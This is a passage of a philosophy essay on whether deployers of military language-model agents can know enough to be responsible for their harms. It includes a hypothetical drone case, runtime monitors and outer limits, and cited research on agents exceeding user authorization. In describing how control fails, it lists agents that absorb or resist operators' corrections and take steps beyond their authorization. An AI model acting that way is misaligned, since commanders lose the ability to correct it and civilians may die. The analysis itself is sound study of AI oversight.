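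A person may also fail to think of an outcome at all. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this limited awareness and note that economists and computer scientists have long studied it, but philosophers have taken it up only recently. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

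Their main example is based on events in Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. She draws up a table with two options, releasing the moth or continuing to dig up the cactus by hand. The table also has two possible states of the world, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. She assigns these states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which are consistent. But the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest, and her table has no column for that. In Australia the moth did wipe out the cactus, though other attempts to control pests with imported species ended badly.

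A calculation shows how much an omission can matter. Suppose a deployer sorts the possible effects of an attack into kinds, and for kind *i* writes *p*ᵢ for its probability and *h*ᵢ for the number of civilians it would kill. The expected number of civilian deaths is then

*p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ.

If she believes there is a 2 percent chance of hitting a farmhouse with five people inside, and that nothing else would harm a civilian, she expects 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 deaths. But suppose there is also a tank of toxic gas she doesn't know about, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of rupturing it, which would kill 1,000 people. That adds one expected death, ten times her estimate. Under risk she can fill in every *p* and *h*, and under uncertainty she is missing some of the *p*'s. Under unawareness a whole term is missing, and she can't tell that from the formula.

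Unawareness is not always an excuse. Steele and Stefánsson apply the term both to early industrialists, who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect, and to people who overlook something familiar because their attention is elsewhere. They group these cases together because in both, the person cannot consider the missing possibility when deciding. But we have to separate the cases when assigning blame, because a commander who forgot that there was a school in the valley was unaware of it in this sense and still should have remembered it.

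### New details and new outcomes

People's awareness can grow in two ways. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate them with a tenant who is deciding whether to buy an apartment. At first she considers only whether her rent will rise. Then she realizes that her landlord might sell the apartment and leave her with nowhere to live. This is an *expansion*, because the new possibility lies outside those she had considered. Later she hears that interest rates may go up. This is a *refinement*, because it splits the possibilities she had into more detailed ones, such as a higher rent with higher interest rates and a higher rent without them.

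This distinction helps with the dispute between Wood and a critic over an agent that contributes to a wrongful death through steps nobody had thought of. If the commander had considered that the agent might misidentify a truck, a new series of steps to that error is only a refinement. If the steps lead to another kind of harm, such as revealing the location of a field hospital to the enemy, she has to expand the set of possibilities. Wood's reply that the exact steps are irrelevant is much stronger in the first case than in the second.

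But a refinement can matter too. Higher interest rates may decide whether the tenant can afford to buy at all. Likewise, a commander who knows that her agent sometimes misidentifies trucks might keep it out of the field if she learned that it nearly always mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. Her earlier description covered this error but was too coarse to show how serious it was.

She could try to complete her description by adding an entry for "anything else". Some philosophers argue that a rational person would always give such an entry a probability above zero. Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general way to model unawareness, though they agree that people can anticipate becoming aware of more, and can learn in which situations this is likely. An officer with a new kind of system may have good reason to expect surprises. But the entry doesn't help her judge the harm, because she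 can't say who would suffer it or how bad it would be. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* makes the related point that, even with ordinary risks, something must be known about an uncertainty before it counts as a risk for anyone.

### A minefield, a loitering munition and a chess program

Suppose soldiers lay 100 mines across a mountain pass and record where each one is. By any later date, each mine has either exploded or not, so there are 2^100 possible results, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which is roughly 300 trillion times the number of sequences open to the agent with 20 tools. The officer who ordered the minefield can still describe what it may do in one sentence: each mine can kill or maim whoever sets it off, whether soldier or child.

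An officer who mines a pass probably can't give the odds that a mine will kill a child, because they depend on who uses the pass in the coming years. But having no estimate of how many children would come that way would be a poor excuse for a child's death. A flood can carry mines beyond the minefield's mapped boundary, but an officer who knows about floods can allow for this, and the mines do the same kind of harm wherever they end up.

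A loitering munition, such as the Harpy, circles over an area until it finds something to attack. People choose the area and program the features that a target must have. For this reason, Schraagen sees no difference in kind between loitering munitions and guided missiles, which people direct at a particular target. This seems right about the type of harm, since in both cases a warhead goes off at some object within reach. But the odds of harm can differ, because someone who has picked a class of targets may not know which one the weapon will find, and so may be unable to check what stands next to it, as they could with a single target. Schraagen himself notes that a broad area increases the danger to bystanders where people live, and that a broad class of targets makes false matches more likely.

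Schraagen calls such weapons "boundedly autonomous", but he uses "bounded" in a different sense, taken from Herbert Simon, who argued that people reason with simplified models of the world because their minds can't cope with its full complexity. Schraagen thinks autonomous systems are bounded in the same way, because they can adapt to only a small part of the variety in real surroundings. That kind of limit doesn't make a system's behavior known, and may make it harder to foresee. Schraagen's example is a self-driving car that can't predict what pigeons on the road will do, so it brakes hard and causes a rear-end collision.

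He also describes a procedure that comes closer to what the no-gap argument needs. An AI helps draw up a plan, which a commander changes or approves before it goes to the drone or robot. The commander can judge what harm the plan might cause before it is carried out. This works as long as the machine keeps to the plan, but an open-ended agent may revise it after a sensor fails.

A chess program is far less predictable than a mine. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so the first two moves can be played in 400 ways, and the number grows quickly after that. If the program plays better than its owner, she often can't predict its next move or explain it afterwards. She knows only that the move will be legal, but that is enough for her purposes because the worst that can happen is that she loses. The kind of unpredictability that worried Matthias and Sparrow is therefore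 compatible with the premise, provided that all the unpredicted behaviors fit a description, such as "legal chess move", whose possible harm the deployer understands.

The same description can become useless when the effects change. Suppose someone connects the chessboard to a battery of guns, and each move to a square fires a shell at a corresponding point in a city. The program still makes only legal moves, and its owner can still recognize one. But she would need a map of the city to judge who might die, because the description "a legal move" doesn't cover where the shells land.

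### A description instead of a list

The no-gap argument needs a description of this informative kind. The description must cover everything the system could do in the deployment, and the deployer must be able to judge from it what sorts of harm are possible, who might suffer them and how bad they could be. She can't weigh a harm she has no idea of, and so can't accept it. But she doesn't have to list the possible behaviors, which may be infinite in number, or predict which one will occur.

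The description also has to be specific enough to help a deployer tell a careful deployment from a reckless one. She could say of almost any armed system that it might kill everyone within range. This may be true, and she can judge how bad it would be. A defender of the no-gap view might add that if she accepts the worst case, she accepts every lesser one as well. But the description fits careful and reckless deployments alike. A better test is whether learning of any behavior the description covers would give her a new reason to hold the system back. The agent that mistakes ambulances for troop carriers fails this test, and so would a mine that sometimes exploded while soldiers were laying it, if the officer had thought only of enemies and passers-by.

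Knowing the odds matters less to the argument. A deployer who goes ahead knowing that she doesn't know the odds is knowingly gambling with other people's lives, and may be more to blame than someone with good figures. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* goes further and argues that armies may sometimes use even unpredictable, self-learning weapons under restricted conditions. Wrong odds are a bigger problem. If a manufacturer tells her that an accident will happen once in a million launches when the true figure is one in ten, she knows what kind of harm she is risking but has been misled about how likely it is. Much of the blame then belongs to the manufacturer, so there is still someone to hold responsible.

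For the agent with 20 tools, "any sequence of these tools" describes the boundary, just as "a legal move" does for the chess program. If the tools only fetch weather reports, the deployer can judge the possible harm from that description. But if one of them sends messages to people with weapons, she also has to know what those messages might lead the recipients to do.

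## Why the premise may fail for agents that plan, task sensors and coordinate assets

Armed forces want agents that draft plans, point sensors and direct groups of vehicles. In each role, the harm an agent can do depends on people and events that would not appear in any list of its tools. How much this matters for the bounded-envelope premise depends partly on what armed forces actually use. Little public information exists about this, and most of it comes from officials and companies with something to promote.

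### What the US military has fielded, tested and planned

The United States has the fullest public record. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, set out its plans in a January 9 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The memo created seven projects to set the pace for the rest of the department. One, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

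The Department of War launched Agent Network on June 25. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action and that the first uses include predictive targeting. The announcement does not show that the agents have been used in combat. The department promised testing throughout development and fielding, so commanders may receive the agents before testing is complete.

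Agents that direct vehicles are at an earlier stage. In January the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said that commanders should be able to state in plain language the effects, constraints, timing and priorities they want, and that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. Breaking Defense (2026) reported a sample order for vehicles to hold their position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

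The competition was still running in November, when the department described the goal as letting one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that evaluators had tested the entries live and that the department planned to publish the results at the end. The prize announcement doesn't specify a language model, but Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to meet its terms, and perhaps the only way.

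At least one company, Scout AI, has already demonstrated such a system with explosives. TechSpot reported that, without human intervention in real time, an off-road vehicle drove to a set point, released drones and directed them to an unarmed truck, where one of them detonated its charge. Scout AI wrote in a press release about its orchestrator that a human operator stays in the loop for supervision. Both descriptions could be true if the operator watches but does not intervene.

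The best-documented AI system in recent combat is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines battlefield data and identifies possible targets. According to officials quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 and had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (The News International, 2026) notes that Maven has also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. The US Defense Department has since been moving its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But software can contain a language model without running it as an open-ended agent, and none of these reports describes such an agent doing Maven's targeting.

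The same caution applies to Lattice, Anduril's command system. It combines data from many sensors into one picture, can recommend sending a drone for a closer look, and can pass tasks to connected weapons. Davidovic uses Lattice to show what an agent might take over, but she knows of no public evidence that it runs on a language-model agent. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* lists it among systems that are "not explicitly plain language-driven". Davidovic also cites press coverage of a 2026 strike on a school in Iran to show how widely the military uses language models, but she doesn't establish that an agent was involved.

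Other developments suggest that the military expects to use agents more. Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire network protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). In May the Pentagon made deals with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks. According to an unnamed source in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), one of these agreements calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The clause suggests that the parties thought such missions were possible, but it doesn't show that any have taken place. Arguments about what these agents could do in war therefore rest mostly on hypothetical cases.

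The way the Department of War is adopting agents may make them harder to know. It wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. If a commander spends months learning how her agent interprets orders and the vendor then replaces the model, some of what she learned may no longer be true. Staff can also build their own agents. An intelligence security official told reporters that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

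In its January memo, the Department of War also tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what people want from it. A defender of the no-gap view could point out that the department has openly accepted a risk, but the memo doesn't specify the risk, and the bounded-envelope premise is about what the deployer of a particular system knows.

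### What a deployer can't list in advance

An agent that drafts plans produces only text. That limit is clear, but a deployer can infer almost nothing from it about the possible harm, because text can recommend anything. Suppose a commander asks for ways to stop enemy supplies from crossing a river, and the agent proposes bombing the bridge, mining the ford or attacking the depot. She can judge these three options, but she can't see what the agent left out, such as a report that the bridge carries the only water main to a town, or a fourth option that would have put nobody at risk. No one could have listed these omissions beforehand, because they depend on which reports were in the database that day and which of them the agent retrieved.

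An agent can also draw conclusions that none of its sources contain. Davidovic imagines one that receives a drone video showing four vehicles, a patrol's report of a "small" convoy, and an intercepted message about fuel that implies a different number of trucks. Older software might average the figures or discard some, but the agent might infer that the disagreement is itself significant. That inference could expose a deception that a tired analyst would miss. It could also be wrong, and the deployer could not have found it in any manual.

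The commands for sensors are easier to list, since a camera can turn only so far and a drone can fly only so long. Knowing what the sensors will miss is harder. While a drone is over one field, it can't cover other places where people may be counting on it. A simpler program has the same problem, but it assigns sensors by written priorities that the deployer can read.

An agent may also change how much evidence it needs. In one of Davidovic's examples, the agent has a record that the shade of trees altered the apparent color of a certain enemy vehicle. When it encounters a similar vehicle in similar surroundings, it may call on another kind of sensor or proceed at a lower confidence level than before. A deployer may have learned in training that the agent reports a vehicle as identified only when it is 90 percent confident. An hour into the operation, this may no longer be true, even though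 nobody has changed a setting.

An agent that coordinates vehicles must also interpret orders that cover several of them at once. If the vehicles must hold their position unless a threat crosses Line Bravo, the system needs some way to determine what counts as a threat. In an older system, a programmer would have had to define it, perhaps as any vehicle above a certain weight that approaches from the east. The definition might be poor, but the deployer could find out that it includes tractors. An orchestrator that runs on a language model infers the meaning from the order and the situation, so it might treat a column of refugees with a military truck among them as a threat on one occasion and not on another.

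The fleet may also change. Scout AI says that its orchestrator reads each vehicle's documentation and then writes instructions in the format the vehicle accepts. An army can therefore add a new kind of drone without rewriting the software. Adding one can also expand the system's envelope, and the person who adds it may not be the commander who gives the orders.

### Four features that make agents useful

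Davidovic attributes the military appeal of language-model agents to their initiative, interpretation, goal-orientedness and dynamic memory. She argues that the same features make human judgment ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain where the agents work. Her conclusion is about human judgment and control, which most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons require in some form. She does not discuss the bounded-envelope premise, so applying these features to it goes beyond her argument.

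These features may make it harder for a deployer to know where the envelope's boundary lies, what harm is possible within it, and how likely that harm is, even though the envelope remains finite.

*Initiative* is an agent's ability to do things that would otherwise need a person's input, including deciding when to ask for that input. An ordinary system asks for help at points its designers fixed, such as when its confidence drops below a set level. An agent can send another sensor instead and carry on. Davidovic adds that even if the designers write explicit instructions about when to ask, the language model still has to interpret them. If a deployer describes the boundary as "It will do nothing important without my approval," whether that is true depends partly on what the agent treats as important. A required approval enforced by other software would not have this weakness.

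*Interpretation* lets the agent work with unsorted, unlabeled material, such as radio transcripts and patrol notes, and with orders in ordinary words. The deployer can state the limits of her order, but she can't always tell which behaviors the agent will treat as within them, such as what it will count as a "threat". Davidovic is more concerned with opacity. Deep learning systems were already hard to explain, and she thinks the problem gets worse when a language model, whose outputs vary by chance, also interprets the rules. In her view, this opacity and the shift of judgment from people to the agent together make it much harder, if not impossible, to assign responsibility for bad outcomes. This is the closest she comes to claiming a responsibility gap, but she gives little separate argument for it.

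*Goal-orientedness* means that the agent breaks an instruction into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set goals of watching the sector, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, then reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar. Davidovic worries that the commander's intent may be lost in this process. The bigger concern for the premise is that a new goal can bring a new kind of harm. An agent that can send messages might request that civilian authorities close a flight path to make unknown aircraft easier to spot, and the closure might delay a plane carrying a patient. A commander who had thought about shooting down the wrong aircraft would not have considered this harm, and it would not fit any category she had used.

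*Dynamic memory* lets the agent use earlier observations and decisions in new situations. Davidovic describes an agent that rated an area as low-threat six hours ago, then raises its rating after receiving radar data resembling a pattern that preceded an ambush. Memory mainly affects what a deployer can know about the odds of failure. If testers start every trial with an empty memory, they learn how often a fresh agent fails, but the rate may be different after six hours of records, and different again if one of the records is wrong. Davidovic points out that learning from experience is also difficult, because an observer who sees an agent respond differently to two situations that look alike may be unable to tell whether it had relevant information that she lacked or made a mistake.

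So the features give a deployer reason to doubt several kinds of knowledge at once, but they don't show that she always lacks all of them. An agent that can only rearrange a list of photographs may have all four features and still be harmless. The features threaten the premise when they are combined with tools or readers that can turn the agent's behavior into serious harm.

Showing that human judgment is ineffectual also does not by itself establish a responsibility gap. Davidovic proposes as a minimum standard that human judgment must be a key part of an ordinary explanation of why an outcome happened. She considers the objection that people can exercise this judgment while they develop and test a system, which resembles Wood's view that decisions before launch are enough. She replies that human judgment can be too remote from an outcome to help explain it, and that this is the case when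 agents form their own goals and revise their plans. She acknowledges that how remote is too remote is one of the most important questions in the debate.

A no-gap theorist could accept all this and still hold the deployer responsible. If a man leaves a loaded gun in a playground and a child fires it, he is to blame, even though the child's actions explain most of what happened and he may never have intended or decided anything about it. Since someone can be responsible for an outcome that is mostly explained by what another did, Davidovic's argument doesn't refute no-gap arguments in general. But the man knew what a loaded gun could do in a child's hands. If an agent's features prevent its deployer from having comparable knowledge, they weaken the no-gap argument that depends on the bounded-envelope premise.

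A commander who could watch the agent and stop it before it did harm would not need to know everything it might do. Davidovic takes this objection seriously, but she thinks no person could follow the agent's work in real time, because it makes too many decisions about too much data. She finds it hard to imagine a way to oversee agents without using other agents. The person in charge would then be judging whether the overseeing agent works properly, rather than whether the vehicle in the picture is an ambulance.

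### The reply that an agent only advises

Officials answer that an agent that drafts plans only advises, and a human decides. If so, the commander doesn't need to know the agent's limits, since she can read its plan and reject it. According to The News International, Palantir similarly says that its Maven software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

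Davidovic replies with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer. The officer doesn't mention a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor files charges, and the suspect turns out to be innocent. Although the prosecutor made the formal decision, the mistake happened mainly because of what the officer chose to pass on. Davidovic argues that, in the same way, a commander who reasons only from data that an agent has selected isn't exercising judgment in any substantive sense.

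The analogy is persuasive about omissions but less helpful about responsibility. Most people would blame the officer for hiding the video, but an agent that leaves out a report can't take that blame. The prosecutor might also share the blame if she had time to look for an alibi and didn't, so much depends on whether the commander could have checked the agent's sources. Maven's 13,000 targets in 38 days average about 342 a day, but that figure doesn't show how many people reviewed them or how long each review took. The reply from human decision works best for a plan that a commander has time to question, and less well when the agent acts on its own between human decisions.

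### Six ways to lose control of an agent

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, looks more closely at what can go wrong after an operation has begun. Sahoo lists six failures that could weaken human control over military agents:

- *Interpretive divergence*: the agent's understanding of an order differs from what the operator meant, perhaps because an enemy has planted false information.
- *Correction absorption*: the agent formally accepts a correction but fits it into its existing plan, so that its behavior hardly changes.
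- *Belief resistance*: the agent has built up its own picture of the situation, and this picture outweighs the operator's correction.
- *Commitment irreversibility*: small tool calls, each of them authorized, add up to something that nobody can undo.
- *State divergence*: during a long operation, the operator's idea of what the agent is doing becomes out of date.
- *Cascade severance*: one agent behaves oddly, others respond defensively and become harder to correct, and their behavior provokes further defensive responses until people lose control of the group.

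According to Sahoo, four of the six have no counterpart in traditional automation, and the other two, commitment irreversibility and state divergence, have only a limited or partial one. For example, a drone that flies between fixed points can't misinterpret an instruction because it doesn't interpret instructions.

Sahoo inferred these failures from what agents can do and did not measure any of them. The paper's main illustration is an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target nearby, and the commander tells them to ignore it. One agent acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the false target. That figure is also invented, and the mission serves mainly to demonstrate Sahoo's proposed safeguards, such as a budget for actions that are hard to reverse. The list is therefore a set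 of hypotheses about how agents could fail, and a deployer cannot use it to estimate how often they do.

Even so, two of the hypotheses, correction absorption and belief resistance, would matter a great deal for the premise if true. A deployer might accept a wide range of possible behaviors because she expects to correct the agent when it goes wrong. Both hypotheses imply that her corrections would be less effective than she thinks, so she would have accepted a narrower range of behaviors than the agent actually has, much like the commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example who overestimate their weapon.

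The list of six failures partly supports the premise, because deployers can now read about them and take them into account. A commander who has never heard that an agent can misread an order is probably not competent to use one. But the list classifies failures by how people lose control, not by what happens next. An agent that absorbs a correction might waste some battery power, or it might keep directing attention to a building that the operator knows is a school. The commander needs to know which of these outcomes is possible in her own operation, and she can't learn that from the general name of the failure.

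### A drone leaves a road

Suppose a commander orders an agent to keep six enemy air-defense vehicles under watch. The agent may move any of four drones within its sector, point their cameras, search a database and send reports. It controls no weapons and can't give orders to anyone who does. Two of the vehicles drive into a wood, and the drone following them loses sight of them. The agent searches for other drones nearby. It finds one circling above a road three miles away, where nothing has moved for an hour, and sends it to the far side of the wood. The drone finds the two vehicles, and the agent reports that all six are under watch again.

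Another unit is planning to bomb a bridge on that road at eleven. The officer in charge has been told to call off the strike if the drone above the road reports civilians. This arrangement is in the strike plan, which nobody has put in the agent's database. At ten to eleven, a bus carrying 30 people fleeing a nearby town reaches the bridge. No camera is pointing at it. The officer receives no warning, takes this to mean the road is clear, and lets the strike go ahead, killing everyone on the bus.

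The agent fired nothing and selected no target, so the Department of War's assurance about Agent Network would be true of it. Its commander had authorized every kind of step it took. The case resembles what Sahoo calls commitment irreversibility, except that another unit's strike made the result irreversible. It also involves a kind of state divergence, since the officer believed the drone was still above the road.

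The deaths result from a combination. Let *M* stand for moving the drone and *S* for planning the strike, and let *h* be the number of civilians killed. If the drone moves and nobody has planned a strike, the bus crosses safely. If the strike is planned and the drone stays, the drone reports the bus and the officer calls off the attack. So

*h*(*M* alone) = 0, *h*(*S* alone) = 0, and *h*(*M* and *S*) = 30.

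A commander who considered what harm each of the agent's possible moves could do by itself would have judged this one harmless. To find the danger, she would have to compare the agent's moves with the plans of every unit that relies on the same drones, and she may not have access to those plans.

In terms of the four questions about an envelope, the agent's behaviors are finite for practical purposes, and the commander can describe their boundary. The agent moves and points four drones within one sector and sends reports. But she can't judge the harm it could cause. She may have considered that it could lose the vehicles or report a truck as a missile launcher, but she did not consider that it could remove a warning that someone else's strike depended on.

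One objection is that everyone knows a drone sent to one place stops watching another, so the commander, who knew the agent would move drones, knew something would go unwatched. If she also knew that other units used these drones to look out for civilians, the objection is sound. The bus on the bridge would then be a specific case of a danger she already had in mind, and she should have checked. But if other units could rely on the drones without telling her, she had no particular reason to consider this kind of harm. Every move the agent could make would leave something unwatched, so knowing this doesn't help her identify which move would lead to deaths.

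The officer who ordered the strike is also an obvious person to blame. He took the absence of a warning as proof that the road was clear, when he could have looked at the drone's video. If that was careless, he is responsible for the deaths and there is no responsibility gap. But his responsibility would come from his own carelessness, not from what the agent's commander knew or accepted, so the bounded-envelope premise would still be false of her deployment.

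Blame is harder to assign if he was careful. Suppose he checked the drone schedule at half past ten, and it still listed the drone as assigned to the road because the schedule updates only once an hour. He accepted the risk of a strike with a drone watching for civilians, and the agent's commander accepted the risk of losing track of some vehicles, but neither accepted the risk of a strike with nobody watching. Both acted sensibly on the information they had. One could still blame whoever let an agent move drones when their schedule was updated only hourly, but that person may have known nothing about this operation.

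A simple program with the rule "if you lose a vehicle, send the nearest idle drone" could have moved the same drone and caused the same deaths. But the commander could have read that rule before the operation and asked what counts as idle. With the agent, she had no such rule to question. Given the same order on another morning, the agent might have accepted a blurrier picture of the vehicles or asked to borrow another unit's camera, and each choice could have endangered different people. She could have forbidden the agent to move the drone that was above the road, but only if she or someone else had known beforehand that the strike depended on that drone.

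## Whether limits on tools, places and effects restore the premise

A deployer may not need to foresee an agent's plans if she can limit what those plans bring about. A dog owner can't predict where his dog will dig, but he knows that the dog won't bite anyone in the street if the fence is high enough. On this defense of the bounded-envelope premise, the deployer can tell from the agent's outer limits what harm is possible. An outer limit is a restriction enforced by something outside the agent, such as a list of permitted tools, a limit on where or when the agent can act, or a required human approval. A program that rejects any command to fly a drone out of its sector is an outer limit, but a written order to stay in the sector isn't, because agents don't always stay within their orders. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded what users had authorized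 in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs.

### A defense from engineering

Engineers already use this approach for machines whose behavior they can't fully verify. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the coming crash, leveled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce a general design in which a monitor watches the main controller and a backup overrides any unsafe command. The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so the controller can be a pilot, a neural network or anything else.

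This seems to be what the premise needs. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a more complex main controller doesn't make the monitor harder to prove safe, and engineers don't have to repeat the proof when the controller is replaced. A commander could then rely on the same limits even if the vendor changed the language model every month.

The guarantee applies to conditions that engineers can write down. For example, if a wingman must stay at least 30 meters from the lead aircraft at the same altitude, the monitor has to ensure that

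√((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²) ≥ 30,

where (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) are the two positions. It also has to act early enough. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. The safe states are therefore only some of the states that the rule allows. To identify them, engineers need a model of how the machine and its surroundings behave, and if reality differs much from the model, the guarantee no longer holds.

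Researchers are now adapting the idea to language-model agents. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a filter built from records of past runs. For any agent that respects it, the filter is meant to keep the probability of an unsafe outcome in a bounded task below a chosen ceiling. Another system, *Soteria* (2026), checks an agent's whole plan against written rules before the agent can use any tool, then blocks violations as the agent carries out the plan.

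*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports the same defense. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. But this definition is also hard to meet. Chin and colleagues point out that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Likewise, a commander could keep her agent within every limit and still fail to prevent the deaths the limits were meant to prevent.

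### Five limits and the drone above the road

The bus on the bridge is a useful test because the agent that moved the drone was already limited to four tools and one sector, and had no weapons.

A list of permitted tools prevents an agent from doing anything that requires a tool not on the list. An agent that can't contact civilian authorities, for example, can't ask them to close a flight path. But the agent can still use the permitted tools in any way. If the commander had withheld the tool for moving drones, the bus would have crossed safely, but the agent could not have followed the vehicles into the wood, which was its job. *Soteria* goes further than a list, since its rules can cover the order of steps and the data that passes between them. However, it assumes that someone has accurately described what each tool does. A description of the tool for moving drones might include the drone's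 new position and remaining battery, but probably not the fact that an officer in another unit was relying on the old position.

Limits on area and time work well for Wood's anti-tank weapon, because it harms only what it hits, at the moment of impact. An agent's actions can also do harm later and elsewhere. Even if the commander had set her agent to switch off at 10:45, the drone would already have left the road, and nobody would have been watching the bridge at eleven. A smaller sector that excluded the road would have kept the drone in place, but she would have needed a reason to draw it that way.

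An agent without access to weapon release can't fire or order anyone else to. This protection is substantial because it rules out the case in which an agent bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It doesn't limit what the agent does to the information that armed people use, as in the drone case, where the strike officer released the bomb himself.

If a human must approve irreversible steps, someone has to recognize which steps are irreversible. A drone can fly back to where it was, so moving it would not normally count as irreversible. The army could require approval for every move, but the agent's commander knew nothing about the strike and would have had no reason to refuse.

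The request would have done more good if it had gone to the strike officer. Suppose the software let any officer reserve a drone and rejected commands to move it without that officer's consent. The strike officer would have reserved the drone above the road, and it would have stayed there. The agent's commander would not have needed to know why. This is probably the best answer to the drone case, because the strike officer is the one who knows the drone is needed there. But it works only if officers know what they rely on and remember to reserve it, and if designers have anticipated this kind of harm. A reservation system for drones would not help a medic whose call for help is delayed because the agent's reports are crowding the radio channel.

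An automatic halt stops the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold. Sahoo proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how well people control the agent, equal to the lowest of six measures. Below 0.4, outside software restricts the agent's tools, and below 0.2 the agent goes into a "safe state", such as returning to base, holding position or powering down. Such a halt could end a failure that the measures detect, but in the drone case there was little to detect, because the agent had interpreted its order correctly and had not resisted any correction.

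A halt could even have caused the deaths. If it had sent all four drones back to base at 10:40, the road would have been unwatched whether or not the agent had moved anything. Auto GCAS can rely on pulling up because that is nearly always better than hitting the ground. A drone has no such maneuver when its presence protects people its operator doesn't know about.

### When permitted acts combine

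The drone case is an instance of a more general problem. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a sequence of steps can violate an overall policy even though each step was permitted. The problem also arises in autonomous driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that most safety filters for vehicles check things like whether the next maneuver will cause a collision, but not whether it leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission.

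Outer limits can still prevent some joint effects. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used outside checks to keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands. No single aircraft causes a collision, so the checks limited what the aircraft did together. This was possible because a collision can be defined by the aircraft's positions, and the checking program had all of them.

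*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) is similar work on surveillance drones. It deals with obligations that apply to a whole swarm throughout a mission, such as rules of engagement, shared budgets and the area the drones must cover. If someone had entered an obligation to keep a camera on the road until eleven, a program of this kind could have flagged the move. But the strike plan was not in the agent's database, so a monitor with the same information could not have checked the move against it.

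The missing information may also be hard to put into a rule. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), which concerns agents in military staff work, considers policies that depend jointly on where things are, what has happened before and what messages mean. Moving the drone was acceptable until someone told the strike officer that it would watch the road. To catch the mistake, a monitor would need to have access to that conversation and interpret it correctly, which might take another language model.

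No limit on the agent restricts what people do with its output. The agent reported truthfully that all six vehicles were under watch. If another officer read this and withdrew the soldiers protecting a village from those vehicles, the accurate report would have contributed to whatever happened there.

### The radio and the staff officer's map

A defender of the premise can answer that the same is true of a radio. Someone can use it to order the shelling of a hospital, and nobody could list in advance every message it might carry. Similarly, a convoy can drive into a minefield because a staff officer's map shows a bridge in the wrong place. But it would be strange to say that armies don't know what their radios and maps can do, or that there is a responsibility gap whenever one contributes to a death. If effects that pass through other people were enough to refute the premise, the premise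 would be false of most military equipment.

This reply shows that the deployer doesn't have to foresee everything people might do with a system's output. But the radio and the map differ from the agent in who makes the choices. A person decides what to say on the radio and can consider who will act on it. The map makes no choices, and its errors stay in the same place, so an officer can find out when it was drawn and send someone to check a doubtful bridge. In the drone case, no person chose to move that drone. The commander was more like an officer who lets somebody else transmit whatever seems useful than one who issues a radio. A soldier given that freedom can answer for his messages, which an agent can't do.

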